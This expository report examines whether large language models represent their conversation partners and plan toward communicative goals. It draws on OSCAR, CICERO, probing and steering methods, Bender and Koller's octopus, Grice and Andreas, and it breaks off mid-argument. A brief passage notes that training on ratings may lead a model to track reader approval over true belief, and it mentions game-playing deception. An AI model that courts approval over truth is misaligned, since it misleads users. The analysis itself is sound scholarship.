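# Whether large language models represent their dialogue partners and plan toward communicative goals

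## What a partner model and a plan would be in a system that predicts words

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer people. People in conversation keep track of whom they are talking to (a child, a colleague, somebody who has got a fact wrong), and they often know what they want to achieve before they have found the words. Nobody designed language models to do either. Researchers disagree about whether training produces these abilities anyway, partly because they leave vague what it would mean for a word predictor to have them. In this report, a *partner model* is information inside a language model about whoever it is talking with, called a *user model* if that is a human user. A *latent plan* is an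 internal state, not written out in words, that represents something the model will say later and helps cause the model to say it.

### How the network computes and what it keeps

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of "linguistics", which OpenAI's GPT-3 splits into "ling", "u" and "istics". The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Before training, the predictions are no better than chance. Training compares each prediction with the token that follows in a real text and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. This long first stage of training is called pretraining.

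Nearly all current models use a design called the Transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list up through a stack of layers, each of which alters it. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. In every layer, components called attention heads bring in material from earlier in the text. For token $i$, a head computes

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, V h_j$$

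where $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ as it enters the layer, $V$ is a learned matrix that extracts part of it, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The network works out the weights afresh for each token, so a head that helps to predict a verb may put most of its weight on a subject twenty words back. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of 96 layers, 9,216 in all, and training can specialise them for different kinds of dependency.

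The sum runs over hidden states rather than words alone, so a model can literally store information. Suppose a message contains the phrase "my teacher says", and a middle layer computes, at the word "teacher", that the writer is probably a schoolchild. The hidden state that holds this result stays unchanged for the rest of the conversation (in practice the software keeps numbers derived from it in memory), and the layers above can use it at every later token without the network having to compute it again. An early guess about where a sentence is heading could persist in the same way.

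Information moves only forward through the text and upward through the layers, which limits this kind of storage. A result that appears only in the top layer at one token can affect the lower layers at the next only through the token the model outputs. Later text also never changes an earlier hidden state. If the writer explains two messages later that she is in fact the teacher, the old states remain, and the correction has to be stored in new states that later tokens weigh more heavily.

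Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Given the opening of a forum thread, it will continue the thread, including other people's replies. Developers then usually train it to act as an assistant, using example conversations and its own replies, which human raters or other models score. The chat format marks which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. This second stage changes the parameters, and therefore what the hidden states contain, but it adds no separate component for storing facts about the user or for planning. If an assistant has a partner model or a latent plan, it is encoded in the same hidden states as everything else the model represents, presumably because it helped the model predict text or earn a good score.

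### Systems with both abilities built in

Older dialogue programs represented the partner and the plan in separate parts that anyone could inspect. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) treated an utterance like any other action, with preconditions and effects, but its effects are mainly on the models that speaker and hearer have of each other. To handle a disagreement, a speaker has to separate his own beliefs from what he thinks the hearer believes. To lie successfully, he needs a third level, because he must also keep track of what the hearer thinks he believes.

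Perrault, Allen and Cohen (1978), in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, describe a program, OSCAR, that plans what to say on this basis by working backwards from a goal. In their example, OSCAR is outside a closed room, believes the user is inside, and has the goal of getting in. The door must be open, and the user could open it if he wanted to, so OSCAR plans a request. It then checks the preconditions against its model of the user. Opening the door takes a key, and in the model the user does not know where the key is. OSCAR therefore adds a second sentence, producing "Please open the door. The key is in the closet." If the model had listed the key's location among the user's beliefs, OSCAR would have left out the second sentence.

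In OSCAR, the direct effect of telling somebody that the door is locked is only that the hearer believes the speaker believes it. A separate step, CONVINCE, is needed for the hearer to believe it too. Perrault and colleagues concede that their version trivialises this step, because knowing that the speaker believes something is enough to convince the hearer. OSCAR therefore plans to change the user's beliefs, but with a very crude account of how beliefs change.

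Researchers who built user-modelling systems disagreed about what counts as a user model. Wahlster (1988), in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models*, argued that not all information about a user counts. If Mr Jones asks a database for his bonus and gets the right figure, the system holds a fact about its user, but nobody would attribute the answer to a user model. Wahlster required explicit assumptions about the user that may matter for how the system conducts the dialogue. His definition fits language models badly because they contain nothing explicit in his sense, but the Mr Jones example still applies. Repeating a user's name from three messages ago shows only that a model can retrieve earlier text.

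Wahlster also separated what a user believes from what the user has said. In his example, a student tells a tutoring program that San Francisco is the capital of California, and the program corrects him. The program should then delete its entry for that belief but keep the record that he said it. A Transformer already has the record, since the old tokens remain available, but it would have to compute the changed belief and carry it forward.

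Meta's CICERO (2022) put a language model inside a scheme of this older kind. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then all move at once. According to Meta (2022), CICERO predicts what everyone will do from the board and the conversations, refines the prediction by planning, and chooses an *intent*, a set of planned actions for itself and the player it is about to write to. A language model then drafts messages from the intent, and filters discard the bad drafts. For example, an intent in which CICERO's unit moves into Bulgaria with the other player's support might produce the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

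The planner assumes that each player $i$ looks for a policy $\pi_i$ (a probability for each possible action) that maximises

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the value the player can expect given what the others do, and $\tau_i$ is what a model that imitates human players would do after this conversation. The second term penalises departures from $\tau_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The conversation therefore influences the predictions but doesn't fully determine them. According to Meta, a system that only imitated people could be misled by a message such as "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!", because in human games such messages follow real agreements.

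In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to put intents into words. Human messages come without intents attached, so a second model labeled each training message with the actions that the sender and recipient would most likely take if the conversation stopped there. Experts then judged messages generated in 126 game situations. The language model's messages were consistent with the plan 76% of the time when it was given neither the board nor the intent, 83% when it was given the board, and 93% when it was given both. So even though the designers built the system to supply a plan, 7% of the messages written with it were not consistent with it.

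CICERO averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games against people, whose own average was 12.4%. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen further games, with over 200 hours of human play, and concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that CICERO wins by strategy and has difficulty with deception and persuasion. This fits its design, in which intents cover only moves on the board. CICERO therefore could not plan to reveal a fact, ask a question or explain itself, all of which Bakhtin and colleagues list as limits. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which offers a way to run any language model on the full game, notes how much CICERO depended on specialised components and on training with human games. A general-purpose model playing Diplomacy has only its hidden states and whatever notes it writes.

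In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) note that language models have no explicit mechanism for planning distant text, and add one to GPT-2 small, a model with 128 million parameters. They group sentences into clusters by meaning, train a planner to predict which clusters the coming sentences will fall into, and feed the predictions to the language model. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, fell from 25.54 with an earlier planner that looked one sentence ahead to 25.32 with ten sampled plans of ten sentences each. The gain is small, but it suggests that GPT-2 small had not already captured all the useful information about the coming text. The experiment does not test whether a far larger model learns an *implicit* planning mechanism without an added planner.

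### Three questions that come apart

In OSCAR, the model of the user, the planned utterance and the aim of changing the user's mind are parts of one mechanism. They may not be combined this way in a trained network, so we should ask separately whether a language model represents its partner, whether it stores a plan for what it will say, and whether any such plan aims to change that partner's mind.

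A child might write to an assistant, "My teacher says whales are the biggest fish. How do they breathe?" The assistant might reply, "They swim up and breathe air through a hole on top of their heads, because whales are mammals, like dogs and like you." Quite different systems could produce this reply.

One system has a partner model but no plan. Its hidden states encode that the writer is a child who thinks whales are fish, and this shifts every prediction towards short words and familiar animals. But nothing inside it represents "mammals" until the sentence reaches "whales are", when that word is simply the most likely to come next. Another system has a latent plan but no partner model. By the time it outputs "They swim", some hidden state already represents "mammals" and steers the sentence to a place where the word will fit, but the system would have given the same sentence to a marine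 biologist who asked the same question.

A system could aim at the hearer's mind without a partner model or a plan, though this is harder to picture. Suppose it scores each candidate word by how far the word would move an *average* reader towards believing that whales are mammals, and outputs the highest-scoring one. It is directed at minds in a thin sense, but it stores nothing about this child or the words ahead. A plan aimed at *this* partner's mind requires more. The system has to represent that the child thinks whales are fish, and it has to have "mammals" planned because of that. A network might contain both pieces of information with no connection between them, if "mammals" were planned only because explanations of how whales breathe usually mention it. If the connection is real, the reply to a child who already knew that whales are mammals should leave out that clause, just as OSCAR's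 second sentence disappears when the user knows where the key is. Philosophers call the aim of producing an effect in a hearer by means of an utterance a *communicative intention*, and only a system with this connection comes close to having one.

### The author and the party addressed

Information about the writer helps a system predict text. In a letter from a doctor to a frightened patient, the doctor's training and habits of phrase affect nearly every word. The patient also affects the wording, but less directly, through what the doctor thinks needs explaining or softening. A model of the author being imitated is therefore different from a model of the person addressed, even when both help predict the same sentence.

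Chat makes the author and the addressee easy to confuse, because the user fills both roles in turn. If the user is a child, the child is the author while the network processes the child's message, and pretraining has shaped the network to pick up whatever helps predict the author's next word. Once the reply begins, the assistant is the author and the child is the addressee. Finding that the hidden states over the child's message encode "child" is therefore weak evidence for a partner model, since tracking the style of the text would produce the same result. Stronger evidence would be that the hidden states over the reply encode "child" as a property of the user, not of the assistant's character, and that this information affects what the reply contains.

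The example also includes a teacher, who neither writes nor reads anything. Kobsa and Wahlster (1988), in their *Preface* to a journal issue on user modelling, report that a workshop of specialists had agreed to treat a user model as a special case of an "agent model", and that some conversations call for models of the other people under discussion. Likewise, a language model that represents what somebody believes has a partner model only if it also represents that person as the one it is answering.

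### Tools for looking inside

Hidden states come without labels, so researchers have to establish what they contain. Millière distinguishes behavioural studies, which examine a model's responses to chosen inputs, from probing studies, which try to decode information from its internal activations, and from interventional studies, which change the internal states to see what happens to the behaviour. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, hidden states among them.)

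A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. A researcher might collect hidden states from many conversations in which the user's age is known, train the probe to tell children from adults, and test it on conversations it has not seen. A high score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents a live display of such readings beside the chat, which lets people see how a chatbot's internal user model represents them on four attributes.

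*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden states while it writes. The direction might be the average difference between its hidden states in conversations with children and in conversations with adults. The researcher then tests whether adding this direction makes replies to an adult more like replies to a child in the predicted ways.

*Activation patching* runs the same model on two different inputs, such as one in which the child thinks whales are fish and one in which she knows they are not. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run into the other, at a chosen layer and token, and checks whether the output changes to match the run the state came from. If it does, that state carries information the reply depends on.

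A *feature* is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to one concept, such as whales or uncertainty. Researchers often find features by training a second network to break activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. They can then suppress or amplify a feature to test what it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses dashboards that would show a chatbot's users which features are influencing its answers and warn them when features that matter for safety become active.

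## The view that language models have no reader in mind and nothing they mean to say

The best-known argument that a language model has no reader in mind and nothing it means to say comes from linguistics. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue from the training data rather than from the model's hidden states. They hold that a system that learns only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, because meaning depends on what speakers are trying to do.

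### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller use *form* for anything about language that one can observe, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a signer's hands. People produce form for a purpose. They want to pass on a fact, get somebody to do something or just be sociable, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the *communicative intent*, which is another name for a communicative intention. Meaning is then a relation

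$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

whose members are pairs $(e, i)$ of an expression and an intent that people can use it to evoke. To understand an utterance is to get from $e$ to $i$. The intent always concerns something outside language, even if that is only a bank account or a world the speaker has made up.

A second relation, $C \subseteq E \times S$, links each expression to its conventional meaning $s$, which stays the same in every context. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits his intent in the situation. The listener recovers $s$, then works out his intent $i$ from what she knows of the situation and guesses about his state of mind. If he tells her that a photographer asked him "to do a Napoleon for the camera", she has to realise that a Napoleon is a pose with one hand inside the coat. On this account, the speaker and listener in an ordinary conversation each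 need a model of the other.

The argument is that both relations link form to something other than form, but a language model's training data contain only form. The data therefore lack the signal a learner would need to learn either relation, and more data of the same kind would not help. If this is right, a language model has no basis for choosing words to suit an intent of its own, or for working out from a message what its reader wants.

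Bender and Koller illustrate the point with two tests. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but on no data from running them. It then has to execute a program. In the other, a model is trained on English text and on photographs, with nothing to link the two, and has to answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous. A system that knew what Java or English means could pass them, and they seem unfair only because the training data left out the meaning.

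Colleagues objected that GitHub also holds unit tests, which are pieces of code stating what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get some of the meaning of Java from these, provided its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This concession may weaken their argument more than they allow, because ordinary text often contains similar information. Novels, court transcripts and forum quarrels record what somebody said, what they wanted and how the other person took it ("I only asked because I was worried about you"). Bender and Koller could answer that these reports are just more form, and that a learner with no understanding of meaning cannot tell a report of an intention from any other string. The disagreement is then over whether a network could learn to use such reports without help, because they make other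 text easier to predict. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues that training on prediction rewards learning to use them.

Research on children gives the sceptics some support. Bender and Koller cite findings that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Children seem to rely on guessing what another person is attending to and trying to say. These findings are about children, though, and a system that reads vastly more text than any child hears might learn language in another way.

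Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems that learn only from predicting strings. They grant that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from reading-comprehension data, which specify how pieces of text relate. They also see promise in dialogues that come with signs of whether an exchange succeeded, such as the listener's gaze. Assistants learn partly from ratings of their own replies, which are at least a crude sign of success. The argument therefore clearly applies to pretraining, but it is doubtful whether it applies to the chatbots people use.

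### The octopus

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can accurately predict B's replies to A. He also notices which words occur in similar contexts. He has never seen the islands, so he could not pick out a coconut from a group of objects.

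O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A as if he were B. He manages small talk, because its purpose is mainly social and the messages only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he sends a reply B often gave to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but she has supplied the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help her, because he can't connect the words with the things they refer to. Bender and Koller remark that O would have failed the Turing test at this point if A had lived long enough to notice the deception.

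In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave a version of the bear message to OpenAI's GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants do much better, so the bear episode has turned out to be a poor forecast of what text predictors would write. Bender and Koller had considered whether O could keep up the pretence given enough text. They answered that people constantly form new intents, so he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But this assumes that a system without understanding can only memorise and cannot generalise.

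Good replies do not refute them either, since O gives an acceptable reply in the catapult episode without understanding anything. The story's weakness is that it stipulates what O learns. He learns which words tend to occur together, and apparently never considers what sort of creatures might be sending the messages, or why. The dispute is over whether a very capable predictor would learn nothing more than that.

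### Why readers see a mind anyway

The following year, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the reader. It claims that text from a language model rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of "the reader's state of mind". The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean. The LessWrong post *Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent* says that its writer long accepted the claim about intent and the reader while denying that language models are stochastic parrots.

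If language models have nothing they mean to say, the apparent coherence of their text needs another explanation. Bender, Gebru and colleagues attribute it partly to the reader. People in conversation share some common ground and model each other's mental states. They use the same abilities when they read a letter or book by a stranger, building a partial picture of who wrote it and what the writer took for granted. Language model output triggers the same process. According to a passage quoted in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, people are prepared to read any string in a language they speak as expressing somebody's intent. People attribute minds even to things far less humanlike than fluent English. In a later talk, *Meaning making with artificial agents*, Bender (2024) cites a 1944 study in which people attributed personalities to moving geometric shapes.

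Given this explanation, the strong impression of a mind that readers get from a chatbot is not evidence that it has one. But the explanation doesn't show that the mind is absent, because readers would have the impression in either case. The other side can also use one of the explanation's premises. If people can infer from the words alone who wrote a text and what the writer assumed about his readers, then the words carry that information, and a network might extract it too. Sceptics have to answer that human readers already know what the words mean.

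### Grice's condition

Bender and Koller give examples of communicative intents but don't analyse what it takes to have one. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In its simplest form, a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends it to produce some effect in a hearer and also intends the hearer to recognise that intention. (Grice added that the recognition should help to bring about the effect.) A host who yawns on purpose so that his guests will think he is tired and leave meets only the first condition, since his trick works best if nobody suspects it. If he says "I'm tired" instead, he meets both, because he wants the guests to see that he is telling them so.

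To meet the first part of this standard in the case of the child who thinks that whales are fish, a text predictor needs an internal state that represents a change in the child's beliefs and helps select the words. A predictor could conceivably learn to represent such changes, because stories and arguments often depend on what somebody comes to believe. It is harder to see how the state would come to select words in order to bring about that change, because the error in pretraining depends only on the next token and not on the effect on any reader. A pretrained network might represent a doctor's intention to reassure a patient and continue the letter as the doctor would, but it would then be imitating an intention, and many people would not count that as having one. Training on ratings changes this, because the raters have read the reply. A state that tracks the effect on readers can now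 raise the score, although the effect it tracks might be approval, which may have little to do with whether the reader ends up with a true belief.

Grice's second part requires the system to also represent what the child takes the reply to be for. OSCAR's designers built in something like this by hand. It rarely matters in a chat, since users know that a reply is meant as an answer, but it does matter when the intention is easy to miss. Suppose an assistant writes "Are you sure whales are fish?" as a hint. An adult will take the hint, but a six-year-old may just say yes. A system that met Grice's second part would represent this likely misunderstanding and therefore make the hint plainer for the child.

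The online article *How AI Learns Words but Not Meaning* reports much the same criticism, that communicative intentions require both goals of one's own and a *theory of mind* (the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others), and that a system optimised only to predict tokens has neither.

In her talk, Bender accepts that some machines have intent. She says a "No parking" sign has none and only represents the intent of the people behind it, and that a calculator is probably best understood in the same way. But she thinks an older kind of flight-enquiry program, which asks for the details it needs and looks up matching flights, does have the intent of eliciting and providing this information, and can recognise a caller's intent within the range of actions it can take. She flatly denies that a language model used as a chatbot can recognise communicative intent. For free text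 generation, the most she suggests is an intent to engage people or supply a plausible continuation, with no commitment to the content. She seems to credit the flight program with intent because its words are tied to something it does. If so, a language model that books flights by operating an airline's website should get at least as much credit, however it learned English.

### Cannot be learned, or will not be found

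Bender and Koller argue that training on text *cannot* produce intentions or models of a dialogue partner. Predicting that researchers will not find any is a different claim, about what existing systems contain. The statement by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about the reader's state of mind reads more naturally as this second claim, though they rely on the first to support it.

The prediction could be right even if the argument of principle is wrong. A network might be able to learn about its readers from text but never do so because simpler methods work well enough. Bender and Koller cite two studies that found such shortcuts in BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items so that single words no longer indicated the answers. On a test of whether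 one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on the words the two sentences shared, and it did significantly worse than chance on examples designed to make this method fail. BERT is far weaker than current models, but the same concern applies to any test on which a model appears to track what people believe. A weaker version of the prediction is that models have internal states that correlate with the reader's beliefs but play no part in producing the reply. Critics of probes have often raised that possibility.

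Finding such states would not necessarily refute the argument of principle. Bender and Koller already accept that a network's internal states capture similarities of meaning between words. They argue that these states are neither conventional meanings, because they lack an interpretation, nor communicative intents, because they would not enable anyone to build a coconut catapult. Someone who holds this view could accept that a hidden state encodes the child's mistake and shapes the correction, and still classify it as a reflection of meaning in form.

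### Replies from philosophy

Perez Leon (2024), in *Do Language Models Communicate?*, replies that the sceptics define communication too strictly. He argues that communicative intent is often absent or unreliable among people too, so it cannot be a necessary condition, and that communication need not refer to the real world. Drawing on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, he treats understanding as the best available interpretation, and concludes that language models could be said to communicate and understand. The objection about the real world does not apply to Bender and Koller, who explicitly allow intents about hypothetical worlds. The objection about intent has some force against their definition of meaning. But it counts language models as communicating by dropping intent from the definition, so it leaves open whether a model has a plan aimed at its reader.

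A related reply separates the meaning of words from the psychology of their speaker. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein imagine somebody who speaks no French reading French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. Whether the sentences he utters mean anything is a separate question from whether he has beliefs and desires. They report a suggestion by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words could be meaningful without any psychology behind them, provided the model belongs to our linguistic community. If that is right, we can't infer whether a model has intentions from whether its output is meaningful, or vice versa.

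Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation and argue that language models satisfy each. Internal states should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They think training counts as such a process. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or the board. The researchers used probes on the network's activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited those activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

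This comes close to Bender and Koller's Java test, since the network saw only strings of moves and still computed the state of the board. A sceptic could reply that the board may count as grammar. Bender and Koller concede that a model can learn hidden grammatical structure from form, and Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not.

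Against the stochastic-parrot view, they argue that training for prediction does not rule out representing the world, because doing so can help a model predict words, such as the next words of a physics textbook. They have no firm opinion on whether the octopus represents the catapult. The octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what people will say about the catapult, but whether it meets the other conditions for representation is unclear. But they maintain that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. As evidence that networks do something similar, they cite Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states and found that the networks' activations encoded probabilities for those states.

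They also point out that people learn from statistical patterns, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender responds to a blunter version of this point, that humans are stochastic parrots too. She agrees that people reuse each other's phrases, but says they do so with communicative intent and because the phrases mean something to them. This is surely true of people, but it gives no way to find out whether a given machine does the same.

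On desires and intentions, Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious. They consider two philosophical accounts. For interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour. Representationalists also require internal states that play the right causal roles. On either account, the system's actions have to hang together. Goldstein and Levinstein find some suggestive evidence in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, and ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents are more impressive, since they split a task into steps, test their work and revise it when something fails. (They often write their plans out, so this success is no evidence of a latent plan.)

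They have doubts because users set the agents' goals, each session starts from a blank slate, and a small change in wording can alter what a model does. They call this last problem, instability, potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One could answer that each session creates a separate agent, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user explains the variation. They leave the question open.

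These doubts are a weaker objection to communicative intentions than to lasting desires. A teacher whose head tells her to explain whales still intends the class to understand, even though the goal came from someone else and her intention need only last as long as the lesson. Instability within a conversation would be a stronger objection. If a trivial rewording of the child's message, with the same mistake in it, made the correction disappear, it would be hard to maintain that the model had been trying to correct the child. Their evidence about representations is also incomplete, because representations of board squares, colours and the locations of cities count against the claim that models have no model of the world but don't show that they have a model of the reader.

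### Which claims an experiment could decide

The claim about the reader is the easiest to test. If a language model does not represent the reader's state of mind, then either no internal state active during the reply should encode what that reader believes, or altering such a state should leave the reply unchanged. The claim that models have no aims directed at readers can also be tested. If it is true, what a model prepares to say should not differ systematically between two readers who differ only in their beliefs. The second part of Grice's account could be tested with hints that one reader will take and another will miss, though a difference in wording would be strong evidence only if it were traced to an internal state.

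Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning is harder to refute by experiment. They discuss translation systems that learn only from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. If such systems became as accurate as those that learn from paired translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their view. But they also suggest that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. Anyone can respond to any success this way, so no score on a task can refute the conclusion. Nor can experiments refute their claim that neural states lack an interpretation. An experiment can establish what a state responds to and what it causes, but people who agree on all of that may still disagree about whether it amounts to meaning or intention.

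Bender also asks who is accountable for a machine's output in the way that people are accountable for what they say. A person who says something false is on record as having said it, and was either lying or misinformed. In February 2024, Air Canada had to honour a bereavement fare policy that its chatbot had given out. The airline was responsible for that commitment regardless of what an inspection of the chatbot's hidden states would have shown.

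## The view that predicting text requires inferring who is speaking, to whom and why

Bender and Koller argue that language models cannot learn about intentions because they learn only from text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, draws a different conclusion from the same fact. People wrote most of the text, each in some state of mind and for some purpose, which affected their choice of words. A network that has to predict those words can therefore reduce its error by representing something about the writer, even if nobody tells it that there are writers.

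### Agents, intentions and utterances

Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and of other people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations then help cause the model's output, much as a writer's state of mind helps cause what she writes.

His picture of a writer comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should turn out. From these she forms an intention $I$, and she acts on it. When the intention is a communicative one, the action is an utterance $U$. A body of text then comes about in three steps:

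$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The process picks a person, then something she wants to communicate, then the words, $U$. Only $U$ ends up in the training data, and a language model learns roughly $p(U)$, the probability of each text averaged over all the writers.

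Suppose a model has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" and must predict what comes next. Facts about rutabagas won't help much, but it would help to represent what else a person who believed this would be likely to believe. Andreas expects networks to learn variables for beliefs and intentions for the same reason that they learn grammatical structure, which is also unlabeled in their training text. Bender and Koller accept the point about grammar, so much of the disagreement is over whether text reflects intentions as regularly as it reflects grammar.

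Andreas points out that a person has her beliefs before she starts a sentence, whereas a model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs. Each word the model outputs narrows down the sort of writer it is imitating.

### An encyclopedia by three kinds of author

Andreas illustrates both claims with a toy encyclopedia of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. The three types were equally common, and nothing in the data identified the authors. He then trained a small LSTM on the documents. An LSTM is an older design than the Transformer and reads one token at a time, carrying a hidden state forward.

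Of the documents the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The network had learned that individual documents are mostly consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. In support of the first claim, a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token recovered the author's type in 98% of new documents. This may be close to the highest possible accuracy. If each token is a whole proposition, and the A and B sets are equally large and do not overlap, one in sixteen O-type authors will by chance draw all five propositions from one set. Even a perfect observer would then misclassify about 2% of documents.

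To support the second claim, Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state over A-type documents. The network then produced A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type statements the rest of the time.

Each "author" in this experiment is only a list of sentences. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller could say that the network learned which strings go together and that talk of belief adds nothing. The experiment cannot rule this out, but it does show that a network with no labels and no component for authors can form a variable that tracks who is writing, and that setting this variable changes what the network writes. Because the encyclopedia's authors have no goals or intended readers, the experiment does not test whether a network can infer why someone is writing or to whom.

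### Reviews, beakers and Professor Smith

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, had found something similar in real text. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict 82 million Amazon reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time, without the star ratings. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on this unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at a positive value, the network wrote praise such as "Best hammock ever!", and when they held it at a negative value, it wrote complaints, though some of these included a friendly sentence.

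The network is very small by current standards, and its English is imperfect. Andreas takes the unit to represent one part of the reviewer's intention, namely to convey a certain attitude. I would be cautious about that reading, because Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. If a reviewer meant to finish with praise but opened with a complaint, the unit would presumably register the complaint first.

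On beliefs, Andreas cites work he did with Li and Nye on text adventures and laboratory instructions. Probes on language models recovered the state of objects with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that the text only implied. When the researchers edited a beaker's representation to mark it as empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour it out.

His evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts contained information about the test questions. The experiment measured only outputs, so it is indirect evidence about what the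 model represents.

### Guessing the speaker by Bayes' rule

The general argument is easier to assess with numbers. Let $z$ be some hidden fact about the writer, $x$ the text so far and $w$ the next word. Then

$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_z p(w \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The best prediction is an average over the possible writers, weighted by how likely each one is given the text so far. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) apply this formula to a hidden "concept" shared by all the sentences of a document to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

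Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are children, and that one user makes a remark that has a probability of 0.20 from a child and 0.01 from an adult. (All these figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{child} \mid \text{remark}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.020}{0.029} \approx 0.69$$

Suppose the user goes on "I asked my", which a child and an adult are equally likely to write, and that the next word is "mum" with probability 0.40 if the user is a child and 0.04 if the user is an adult. Without using the earlier remark, a predictor would give "mum" a probability of $0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.04 \approx 0.08$. Using it, the predictor would give $0.69 \times 0.40 + 0.31 \times 0.04 \approx 0.29$. In pretraining, the error on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. If that token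 is "mum", the error falls from about 2.6 to 1.2. The revised guess will sometimes increase the error, since 31% of the people who make this remark are adults, but it lowers the average error.

Evidence accumulates by addition if we write the rule in terms of odds:

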